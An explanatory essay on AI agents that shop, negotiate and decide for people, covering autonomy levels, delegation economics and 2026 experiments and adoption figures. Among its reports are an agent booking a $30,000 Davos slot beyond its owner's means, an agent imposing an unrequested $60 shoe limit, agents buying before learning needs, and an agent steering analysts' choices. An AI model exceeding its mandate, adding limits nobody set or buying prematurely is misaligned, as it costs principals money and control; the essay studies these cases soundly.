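# Digital agents that decide, negotiate and forecast on people's behalf

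## What it means to hand a decision to a digital agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as searching, messaging or paying, towards a goal that someone has set. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Law and economics have used that term for centuries, mostly for people who sent a broker or a ship's captain to do business for them. Those people faced many of the same problems that digital agents raise now, such as how much to tell the agent and how much to let it decide alone.

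Delegation means letting an agent make a choice that the principal would otherwise make. Someone who searches online for "broadband" and picks from the results has had help but has delegated very little. The agent's mandate is the instructions and limits that define its authority to act. A mandate can state the goal clearly and still lack a necessary limit. CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a start-up founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford, and no price ceiling stopped the deal.

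### One errand, step by step

Suppose a household pays $70 a month for its internet connection and tells an agent, "get me a cheaper internet plan". The agent works in a loop. The AI model reads the instruction and a record of everything that has happened so far, then picks an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model picks again. The loop ends when the model judges the job done, when it reaches a limit, or when somebody stops it.

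The household starts by giving the agent an instruction, which leaves out most of what the agent needs to know. It may not say how fast the connection must be, whether the household would sign a two-year contract, or whether it minds changing provider. The agent can ask, look for answers in old bills and emails, or guess. Asking causes little trouble at this point because the agent hasn't acted yet.

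Then the agent searches providers' pages and comparison sites, which hardly any agent asks permission to do. Next it compares the plans, making choices that are easy to miss. For example, a $45 plan with a two-year contract may be better than a $52 plan that the family can leave at any time, depending on how likely they are to move. The agent usually makes this judgment without consulting the family, and it shows them only three plans after dropping thirty others.

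Contacting the provider is the first step that involves someone other than the user and the agent. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times columnist describes reaching this step with Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse had found a similar, cheaper plan from the columnist's existing provider. It then asked whether it should phone the customer service line and "ask for the retention team", the staff whose job is to keep customers from leaving. Muse waited for approval before calling, but another agent, or Muse with different settings, could call without asking.

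Suppose the retention clerk offers $50 a month for a two-year contract. The agent needs to know the household's reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. It can accept, refuse, make a counter-offer, or break off to check with the household. Checking is awkward because the clerk is waiting and the offer may expire when the call ends. An agent with authority to accept anything under $55 has no need to check the price, but it has no instructions about the two-year term.

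Current products most often put a human check, or a hard limit in place of one, at the payment step. Walmart, for instance, lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Finally, the agent reports what it did to the household. Unless someone reads the call transcript, this report is all the household knows about the bargaining, and it will shape the next mandate.

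A single approval at the payment step covers less of the decision than it seems to, because the agent has already chosen which plans to show the household.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

The standard way to describe such arrangements comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) set out ten levels at which an operator on a ship and a computer on a distant vehicle could divide the work. The table paraphrases each level and applies it to the internet plan.

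| Level | Who does what | The internet plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to handing the computer an action to carry out | The household finds a plan and has the agent submit the form |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The agent lists the plans on sale at the address |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow | The agent recommends the $50 plan |
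| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not carry it out | The agent drafts the order; the household sends it or leaves it |
| 5 | The computer carries out the action if the human approves | The agent orders after a yes |
| 6 | The computer tells the human in good time to stop the action | The agent will switch on Friday unless the household objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards | The agent switches, then reports |
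| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only on request | The household learns of the switch if it asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The household hears if the agent judges the switch worth a message |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The agent watches prices for years and switches as it sees fit |

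At levels 2 to 4, the agent gives advice. At level 5, it acts once the human approves. From level 6 upwards, it acts on its own, though at level 6 the human can still veto the action if they read the agent's message in time.

The scale fits a single decision better than it fits an errand. In the example above, the agent opens web pages at level 7 or 8, ranks plans at level 3, and pays at level 5, all within ten minutes. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025) proposed a scale for these newer agents based on the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent as needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and offers preferences or expertise when it asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a step, such as a payment. An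 observer can watch the agent and switch it off. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent check with the user at every step or let a less capable one act without asking.

Existing products differ in how much they leave to the customer. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes how Reuters journalists gave Muse a $200 budget for gifts to five fictional relatives in November 2026. Muse suggested gifts and asked the journalists for approval before completing purchases. According to CBS News, Amazon's assistant Rufus could track a product's price, alert the customer when it reached a chosen level and complete the purchase. Yet a report by the fraud-prevention firm Riskified, summarised by The Paypers, lists Rufus among the shopping assistants that leave final approval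 to the customer. The two descriptions may differ only over when approval happens. A customer who says "buy it if it falls below $80" has approved the purchase in advance, which is roughly what any mandate does.

### Agents before language models

Software held mandates long before chatbots. The online auction site eBay popularised proxy bidding in the 1990s. A bidder tells the site the most she would pay, and the site bids for her, always by the smallest step that keeps her in front. If her limit is $50, her only rival's is $40 and the step is $1, she wins at $41. The mandate is one number, and the program has no discretion. At the MIT Media Lab, Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes (1996) went further with *Kasbah*, a marketplace where people created agents to buy and sell second-hand goods. A seller gave the agent an asking price, a floor, a deadline and a curve for lowering the price. With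 an asking price of $100, a floor of $60 and ten days to sell, an agent following a straight line would ask $80 on day five. One following a cubic curve would still ask $95 and leave most of the reduction for the last five days. Buying agents made bids, which selling agents could accept or reject.

Securities markets took automation furthest. Programs that split a large order into small ones, or quote prices on both sides of a market, have long done much of the trading that people on exchange floors once did. Their mandates are formulas, which they follow even when the formulas are bad. According to a joint report that US market regulators published in September 2010, a fund set a program on 6 May that year to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a pace of 9% of recent trading volume, with no condition on price or time. Other traders were rapidly buying and selling the same contracts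 among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster as the market fell. How much of that afternoon's "flash crash" the program caused is still disputed.

In all these cases, somebody had to fix the agent's goals and its possible messages in advance. Language models removed both restrictions. A principal can now give an instruction in ordinary words, and the model turns it into steps that no programmer listed. The other side needs no matching software, because the agent can write to or speak with anyone who handles customers. Google's Duplex, shown in 2018, phoned restaurants and hair salons, but it could handle only narrow tasks such as bookings. A retention clerk might now offer an agent six free months and a new router in return for a longer contract. Kasbah had no message for such an offer, but a language-model agent can weigh it, ask about the router, and propose twelve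 months instead.

The drawback of this freedom is that the agent fills gaps in its mandate itself, sometimes oddly. When the Reuters testers asked Muse for athletic shoes, it set its own limit of $60 to stay within the total budget and suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the testers prompted it to raise the shoe budget, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. A Kasbah agent could not have set its own limit, because its owner would have had to type one in.

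### How far use has gone by late 2026

The 2026 holiday season was the first in which widely available assistants could complete purchases as well as hunt for deals, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). The most prominent is Muse, which Meta launched in September. It can send emails, book travel and make transactions, according to a Reuters report relayed by Newsbeast, and in the internet-plan case it also made phone calls. Muse passed 10 million downloads within about two months, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than a quarter of its weekly users shop with it. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet have fewer users. Before releasing Dots, OpenAI let shoppers check out inside ChatGPT and then backed away from the feature, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the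 Humans?* Amazon offers Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus in spring 2026, and a "Buy For Me" tool, which Retail Week describes as buying items Amazon does not stock from other retailers.

Such agents complete a tiny share of purchases. The most widely quoted figure is 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, but its origin is unclear. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, a Swedish report that draws on CNBC, attributes it to the consultancy Bain. etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026), which also draws on CNBC, gives no source for the number. *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, takes it from The Next Web and adds that agents' share by value is 0.2%. None of the three explains how the transactions were counted, so 0.4% is best read as an order of magnitude.

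Other counts also show that agents make a small share of purchases. The payment company Stripe runs Link, a digital wallet that connects AI assistants to people's money. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that agents placed $20 million of orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days of 2025 were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that the fraud-prevention company Accertify found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but that these orders made up well under 1% of purchases.

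Estimates of the size of a typical agent order differ. If agents make 0.4% of transactions but 0.2% of sales by value, their average order is half the overall average. Yet Forter, another fraud-prevention firm, put agents' average order at $221, against $98 for people who bought directly. The firms track different sets of shops, and a worldwide figure may include many small orders in China, but that is a guess.

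Spending through digital agents is growing fast, from almost nothing. Hamann (2026) reports in *Lehren aus dem Black Friday und Cyber Monday 2026* that daily spending through Stripe's agent wallet in mid-November was nearly 80 times its level in early September. On Black Friday it was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, but Adobe's figures for all US online shopping rose much more between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Agents' share of spending therefore probably fell on Black Friday.

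Surveys show more people experimenting with agents than transaction counts suggest, because they include anyone who has tried an agent even once. In a survey of over 2,500 consumers in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia by the software company Salesforce, about 31% had tried a personal agent and 8% had let AI buy something for them, as IT Masters Mag reports in *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). In a separate survey by the payments firm Global Payments, 39% of shoppers in China had bought through agents. Most agent users in Salesforce's sample limited the agent's access to their money. Only 9% gave it unlimited access to their finances, and 36% had set up a separate credit card for it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Salesforce* (2026). Reluctance only partly explains the low number of purchases. Agents failed about 43% of the shopping tasks in a test by Visa, and Amazon and several other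 retailers limit or block outside agents.

Much larger figures also circulate, but most of them measure something else. Adobe found that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy on Cyber Monday than other visitors. These visitors clicked a link in a chatbot and then shopped for themselves, and Adobe did not say what share of all visits they made up, as etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out. It is also uncertain whether visitors from AI services are more likely to buy. Quantum Metric, an analytics firm, found that in the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits.

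Forecasts use an even broader definition, and they tend to come from firms that sell advice or software for the shift they predict. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, expected AI to "influence" 21% of online sales in the week to Cyber Monday. It says it extrapolates its estimates from its own and others' data, using market assumptions. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts agents' share of US online retail at 15% to 25% by 2030, but Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that this includes sales that agents "initiate, influence or complete", so it cannot be compared with the 0.4%. McKinsey, also a consultancy, and the retail-property association ICSC predict up to $1 trillion in US revenue by the same year.

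The market researcher EMARKETER has published estimates using both definitions, and they differ widely. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at just under $50 billion in 2026, roughly 3% of US online sales. Digiday quotes EMARKETER's forecast for purchases that agents complete from start to finish as $1.44 billion in the same year, or a little under 0.1%.

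## When delegation pays, and how an agent learns what its principal wants

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for delegating a decision to an agent. The agent may decide better than the person would, because it knows more or compares options more carefully. Or it may decide about as well, or even somewhat worse, but save the person a lot of work. For example, a household that spent an evening reading broadband tariffs might save $240 a year, while its agent might save it $200. The household should still use the agent if it values the evening at more than $40.

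Agents also make some jobs worth starting that would otherwise take too much effort. Few people would ask forty plumbers for a quote or check a fare every hour for three months, but an agent can easily do both. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where people already pay a human agent or rely on a large matching platform, as they do when they sell a home, look for a job or hire a freelancer. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many possible partners, and someone who deals once a decade often faces someone who deals every day. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, finds this convincing for the early years. He thinks that once firms rebuild their processes around agents, the gains may come from huge numbers of tiny purchases, some for less than a cent, that no human would bother to approve.

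### Selling a house and buying one

How well an agent can stand in for a principal depends heavily on how many separate things she cares about. Shahidi and colleagues call this the dimensionality of her preferences and expect it to be a key predictor of whether people use agents in a given market. They compare selling a house with buying one.

A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to know how she trades one against the other. Suppose she would give up $2,000 for each week sooner the sale completes. She has an offer of $400,000 with completion in two weeks and another of $410,000 with completion in eight. Avoiding the six-week delay is worth $12,000 to her, more than the extra $10,000, so the agent should take the lower offer.

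A house buyer may care about twelve features, including the commute, the schools, the safety of the street, the price, the resale value, and the size, layout, style and age of the house. To trade these features against one another, her agent needs eleven exchange rates like the seller's. Each rate may also depend on other features, since a garden matters less to someone who lives beside a park. Any of the 66 pairs of features could interact in this way.

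Home buying is therefore an awkward case for the theory. The purchase is rare and expensive and the other party is an expert, which should draw people to agents, but it is also among the hardest purchases for an agent to get right. Rothschild's distinction between assisting with a task and transacting on the principal's behalf removes part of the difficulty. An agent that reads 2,000 listings and sends the buyer fifteen needs only a rough idea of what she wants, because she can correct it when she visits, though she will never visit a house that it wrongly dropped. An agent with authority to sign the contract needs to know nearly everything she cares about.

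### What a limit on the mandate is worth

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out how much freedom to give an agent whose aims differ slightly from the principal's, first in his doctoral thesis of 1977 and then in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, and the principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently, so she can only choose which actions to permit.

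In the standard example, the right action is a number, θ (theta), that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows θ. If the agent takes action *a*, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If free to choose, the agent picks θ + b, where b is its bias.

Suppose a family wants a laptop. The right price is between $500 and $1,500, depending on what the shops have in stock and what the children's courses require. On the model's scale, 0 stands for $500 and 1 for $1,500. The agent studies the market and finds the right price, but it favors a price $200 higher, so b is 0.2.

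If the family ignores the agent and does no research, its best choice is the midpoint, $1,000. That choice can be off by as much as $500, and its squared error averages 1/12, or 0.083. If the agent decides freely, its choice is always off by $200, a squared error of b², or 0.040. The family should delegate because the agent's bias causes less error than the family's own lack of knowledge.

It can do better with a price cap of 1 − b, which is $1,300 here. When the right price is below $1,100, the cap changes nothing and the agent still overspends by $200. When the right price is $1,200, the agent would have spent $1,400, so the cap halves its error. At $1,300, the agent spends exactly the right amount. At $1,500, it spends $200 too little, which is no worse than overspending by $200 without a cap. So this cap never increases the error, and it reduces the error in most cases where it binds.

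The formula adds the losses over two parts of the range. Over a length of 1 − 2b, the cap has no effect and the loss is b² in each case. Over the remaining length, 2b, the cap binds and the losses add up to 2b³/3. The total is b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3, which simplifies to b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029 in the example. The table also gives the square root of each loss, in dollars, as a measure of the typical miss.

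| Arrangement | Average loss | With b = 0.2 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family picks $1,000 without research | 1/12 | 0.083 | $289 |
| The agent decides freely | b² | 0.040 | $200 |
| The agent decides up to a cap of $1,300 | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.029 | $171 |

The best cap equals the average right price among the cases in which it binds. Those cases run from $1,100 to $1,500, so their average is $1,300. A larger bias requires a lower cap. With b at 0.3, an agent with no cap produces a loss of 0.090, which is worse than guessing, while a $1,200 cap reduces the loss to 0.054. Once b reaches 0.5, the best cap is $1,000, the price the family would have picked anyway, so the agent's knowledge is worth nothing to the family.

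The family could also do the research itself. Suppose a weekend of reading reviews would reveal the right price exactly, and let *c* be the family's loss from giving up the weekend, in the same units as the other losses. If the alternative is an agent with no cap, the research is worth doing when *c* is less than 0.040, but a good cap lowers that threshold to 0.029. When *c* is between 0.029 and 0.040, adding the cap therefore means the family should delegate instead of doing the research itself. The real thresholds are probably lower, because tired people misread reviews too.

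### Who decides when the principal only approves

A manager who keeps the final say may still decide little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The gap between them comes from differences in information. A manager who has not studied the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, because picking an option blindly could go badly and doing nothing wastes the opportunity.

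Their model can describe the internet plan. Suppose the household studies the market itself on 30% of such errands and picks its own best plan, worth $300 a year. On the other 70% it relies on the agent, which finds a decent plan nine times in ten. Because the agent's idea of a good plan differs a little from the household's, its choice is worth only $240. The household has formal authority throughout, but the agent has real authority on 63% of errands. The household gains about $241 on average. If it never did its own research, it would gain $216, so that research is worth about $25 per errand. A household that values the time at more than that should approve whatever the agent brings.

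Aghion and Tirole also give bosses a reason to hand over formal authority. Subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less work into finding good projects. I see no counterpart to this in software, which won't search less thoroughly because its earlier suggestions failed, so the main drawback of checking an AI agent is the time it takes the checker.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much real authority an agent can have. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes how 50 professional data analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme. Each analyst made four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A hidden coin toss determined which method the agent would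 argue for, and the researchers barred it from misleading anyone. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When the agent disagreed with a view an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

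The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so agents in everyday use probably have less influence. Both methods were also reasonable, and the analysts had little reason to resist them. They worked faster with the agent and made fewer serious mistakes, but it influenced them even though each had formal authority over every choice.

Counting who makes each decision can miss this kind of influence. Anthropic used a classifier to sort the decisions in Claude Code sessions into planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This seems a sensible division of labour, but a user who adopts the agent's argument and types it as an instruction may well count as having made the decision.

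### Where an AI agent's bias comes from

Economists usually attribute the bias b to self-interest. A salesman on commission, for example, prefers to sell expensive laptops. An AI agent can acquire a similar bias from the company that supplies it, but it can also make errors that benefit no one. Shahidi and colleagues trace such errors to two limits, one on the principal's side and one on the agent's.

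The principal cannot state everything she wants. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of ranking the whole Netflix catalogue, which nobody would do just to get a better recommendation. Putting 5,000 titles in exact order would take more than 54,000 yes-or-no comparisons. People therefore give a short instruction and leave the agent to fill in the rest, as Muse did when it set its own $60 limit on athletic shoes.

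The agent can also misread what the principal says. It may draw the wrong inference from a true statement or make up a preference she never expressed. An agent that accepts any sentence as an instruction has more ways to misunderstand its user than older recommendation software, which took in a fixed set of data, such as viewing histories, and returned a fixed kind of answer.

These misreadings can all lean the same way, in which case they have the same effect as Holmström's b. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude-based agent how he thinks about risk, then gave it $100,000 in pretend money to trade. The agent kept drifting back to large, stable companies, and Nesler had to override it repeatedly to get the riskier trades he wanted. The newspaper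 attributes this to the training data, which is full of cautious financial advice. When an instruction leaves a gap, the model fills it with what a typical adviser would recommend.

Nesler's agent took too little risk, so a spending cap would not have helped him. He needed a spending minimum. Unlike Holmström's principal, he could also correct his agent's bias with an instruction. If she tells a salesman who wants a bigger commission to aim $200 lower, he can inflate his figures to make up for it. Software that merely misreads its principal has no motive to do that, so an instruction works once the principal knows the direction and size of the bias. Nesler eventually tuned his agent to his liking, and it returned about 7% over 30 days while the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 4.5%. Thirty days of simulated trading are very weak evidence of the agent's skill, but they do suggest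 that he got it to take more risk.

Limits are more useful against errors that the principal cannot predict. If the laptop agent is $200 too high half the time and $200 too low the other half, and the family can't tell which, no instruction to aim higher or lower will help. Without limits, the loss is again 0.040. With a cap of $1,300 and a floor of $700, it falls to 0.029, as it did when the agent was always too high.

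*Agentic Interactions* finds that people also differ a good deal in how well they instruct an agent, an ability it calls "machine fluency". When people's agents dealt with one another, the principals' gender and personality helped to explain the results, even though the agents had no information about their principals' characteristics. Presumably these traits shaped the instructions. The paper also warns of "specification hazard", the risk that an agent faithfully follows flawed instructions to a bad result. The term resembles "moral hazard", the economists' name for the risk that an agent slacks when nobody is watching.

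Rothschild objects that critics blame agents for their principals' vagueness. People are often unsure what they want, and they change their minds as they see what is on offer. An agent cannot learn a preference that does not exist yet, and it may do more good by helping its principal form one. He also complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an ideal, nearly all-knowing chooser instead of the people they would replace. Those people make mistakes too, as when a husband picks out a novel for his wife. I think his objection is fair when an agent is assisting, because the principal can refine her wishes as she goes. It is weaker when the agent has already signed a two-year contract based on a preference its principal was still forming.

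### Errors that grow with the number of dimensions

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Annie Liang, 2025) models agents that search for a match, as in dating or hiring, on behalf of principals they know imperfectly. Each person is a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each trait that matters, and the closer two people's points are, the better they suit each other. Each person's AI representative is a noisy copy of that person's point, near it but not on it.

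Liang compares meeting a few candidates in person and choosing the closest with leaving the search to a platform, which picks the candidate whose representative is closest to the person's own. The platform can search any number of candidates, but only through their representatives. She proves that some finite number of meetings in person beats a search through infinitely many representatives. Two meetings are enough when the number of dimensions is large.

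A simplified calculation, in which traits and errors follow bell curves, helps to explain this surprising result. It keeps the average squared distance between two strangers at 1, so each trait matters less as the number of traits grows. The representative's error on each trait stays the same size, set so that with five traits the errors vary as much as the traits do. With an unlimited pool, the platform can always find two identical representatives, but the people they represent still differ because both representatives contain errors. With five traits, the average squared distance between those people is 0.5, clearly better than the 0.7 or so from meeting two people and choosing the closer. With 100 traits, the distance is 0.95 for the platform's match, hardly better than for a stranger, and 0.93 for the closer of two people met in person.

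The shortfall in the platform's match comes entirely from errors in the copies, so more accurate copies would fix it, but more candidates would not. The calculation also assumes that errors on each trait stay the same size as the number of traits grows. If copies were proportionally more accurate about traits that matter less, the platform would keep its advantage at any number of dimensions. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the data each agent has. An agent may have ten years of someone's grocery orders but only a paragraph about what she wants in a colleague.

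Liang's result also fits the difference between selling and buying a house. The seller's agent works with two dimensions, where a small error does little harm and a wide search for buyers is worthwhile, while the buyer's agent works with a dozen or more dimensions.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns about its principal from a short conversation, and how much the gaps in that knowledge hurt the results. It followed Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings. This time, employees at six of the company's offices, 201 in all according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, each brought in a book to give away. They each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with other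 people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

To score the agents, the researchers had participants rank ten books and compared each ranking with the agent's own. The agent and its principal agreed on which book was better in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It would be hard to do much better in five minutes by asking the principal to compare books two at a time, since even a perfect interviewer would need at least 22 comparisons to put all ten in order.

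Still, an agent with 61% agreement could often disappoint its principal. If readers' enjoyment of books and the agents' estimates of it both follow bell curves, 61% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.34 between them. An agent that picked the book it rated highest of the ten would then give its principal about a third of the benefit over a random book that she would get by choosing for herself. By Rothschild's standard, though, it would be better to compare the agent with a colleague who had the same five minutes.

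The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their participants, and less because of how they traded. For example, a participant who loves short, bleak novels might happen to talk about a thriller she had just finished. Her agent might then outbid two rivals for a popular thriller, trading faultlessly but getting her the wrong book. Better negotiation would not have helped, because the agent had misjudged what she wanted.

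The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. Half the agents had orders to be ruthless, and half had orders to make sure everyone else also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, Realtid reports. Replacing Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, with the more powerful Opus made a difference of roughly 0.12, about six times as much. Part of the small gap between ruthless and cooperative agents reflects obedience rather than weak bargaining, because the cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted worse swaps so that every participant would get a book, as The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* notes.

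These results suggest that a principal with only five minutes does better to describe what she wants than how her agent should bargain. It is hard to say how far they apply to other purchases. The participants worked for the company that makes the agents, and the most they risked was getting a dull book. Books may also be an easy case. Readers can name authors and genres they like, and a model trained on reviews of most well-known books can infer a lot from three titles, whereas few people could describe the terms they want in a job as briefly.

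Human intermediaries face checks that agents lack. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. According to Realtid, the researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The ten-book ranking already works as such a test. Before looking for a flat, an agent could show its principal six listings, predict her ranking, and then ask her to rank them. If its prediction is badly wrong, it should ask her more about what she wants before it contacts a landlord.

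### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent with incomplete knowledge has to judge when to act on its best guess and when to ask its principal. Shahidi and colleagues call this skill "meta-rationality" and consider it a central problem in designing agents. Decision theory offers a starting point. A question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption, and the answer has value only if it could change what the agent does.

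Suppose the agent must choose between a $45-a-month plan with a two-year contract and a $52-a-month plan that the household can leave at any time. If the family stays for two years, the contract saves it $168. If it moves after one year and has to pay a $200 exit fee, the contract leaves it $116 worse off. If the agent puts the chance of a move at 20%, the contract saves $111 on average, so the agent should choose it if it can't ask. But if the family knows its own plans, asking would prevent a $116 mistake one time in five, so the question is worth about $23. At a 5% chance of moving, the question is worth less than $6, and the agent should probably sign without asking. The question is worth the most, nearly $69, when the chance of a move is about 59%, because the two plans then cost the same on average.

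This calculation depends on the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. An agent that puts the chance of a move at 5% when it is 50% will not ask or see a need to explain itself. Misreading the principal is especially dangerous because an agent that has misunderstood an instruction has no doubts that would prompt it to check. Sebastian Heyneman's agent, for example, may have seen nothing to question in the Davos deal. The risk of such unnoticed errors is one argument for hard limits, which apply whether or not the agent notices a problem.

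A limit can also trigger a question. Many people would tell an agent to check with them before going over budget, which is sound advice for preventing a disastrous purchase but may not be the best use of a question in ordinary cases. In the laptop example, when the agent hits the $1,300 cap, the cap is already a decent choice, and the right answer would improve the result by only 0.013 on average. Below the cap, the agent is always $200 too high, and the right answer would improve the result by 0.040. If the family has time for only one question, it might do better to review a purchase comfortably under budget.

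Interruptions become more of a burden as people run more agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and this sort of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, according to Inc. Russia.

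The same study found that agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a human to reply. That figure overstates the waste because an idle agent costs very little, but delay matters when someone else, like the retention clerk, is also waiting. Anthropic is also an extreme case because its staff use agents far more than most people do. A household with one agent and three errands a month has time to answer the agent's questions.

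Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better answers. The data analysts who sided with their agent 86% of the time were free to disagree. Someone who has approved forty sensible requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia makes a similar point about workers who find, month after month, that checking rarely changes the result. An agent can learn more by asking about the principal's situation than by asking her to approve its conclusion. If it is choosing a broadband tariff, for example, it could ask whether she might move within two years, since she knows more than the agent about her plans but less about tariffs.

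An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking early, since one answer at the start of an errand can settle many later choices. Or it can choose an option that is easy to undo, such as a shop with free returns or a plan with a cooling-off period, and tell its principal afterwards. A wrong guess then does less harm, so fewer questions are worth asking. If the $200 exit fee fell to zero, the family could take the contract without knowing whether it would move, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

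Anthropic has been asking law firms how human representatives handle these judgments, according to a Financial Times report that The Insider and Realtid both summarise. The company wants to know how hard an agent should push, how often it should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how far it should trust other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is to have the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and limits, rather like a power of attorney. Whether the other side must respect those limits is a legal matter. The document would at least put some of the principal's unstated wishes in writing before the agent starts work, though it would not cover a term that nobody thought of.

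## Agents that choose and buy: errors, steering and access

When a shopper tells an agent, "I need a new TV," the agent has to find out what she wants, turn that into search terms, read the results, drop most of them and compare the rest before it can buy one. It also has to decide how much to do without her. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when agents should buy without asking, treats that decision as a ladder that runs from recommending a product to shortlisting it, putting it in the cart, going to the checkout and completing the purchase.

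Errors add up. If the best television for her has a 90% chance of getting through each of four steps, the agent chooses it only 66% of the time.

Instructions can also push an agent from recommending a product to buying it. In the study's tests, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) stated that the shopper wanted a completed purchase, that the agent should avoid contacting her, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. One safeguard in the study is a second, cheaper model that reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, so the instruction to complete the purchase can't influence it. If this model finds too little to justify buying, the software makes the agent ask for confirmation.

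### Visa's test of 22 models

The payment company Visa tested how well models find out what a customer needs and choose accordingly. It gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping jobs, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal-care appliance, and each model tried each job three times. In the TV job, the customer mentions that a relative recommended a brand and that she has a membership with another company. She doesn't mention her budget, the video formats she needs or the fact that she plays games, so the model has to find these out in conversation. If no available product fits, the model should buy nothing. A model fails if it guesses correctly without learning enough to justify its choice.

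The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. The five that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. That comparison is partly circular, because missing a requirement is one way to fail a run. The five most expensive models also did somewhat better than the five cheapest, passing 67.1% of runs compared with 50.2%.

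In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Realtid describes these as purchases that didn't meet the user's requirements, but Visa's count also includes runs in which the model bought before it had learned all the requirements. Some of those customers may have got a suitable television by luck, so the share of wrong purchases was probably lower.

The models were also inconsistent. They succeeded on all three attempts in only 34.2% of model-job pairs. Given the overall pass rate, the same model must have both passed and failed the same job in at least another third of pairs. A shopper who gets one good result from an agent therefore can't assume it will succeed at the same job again.

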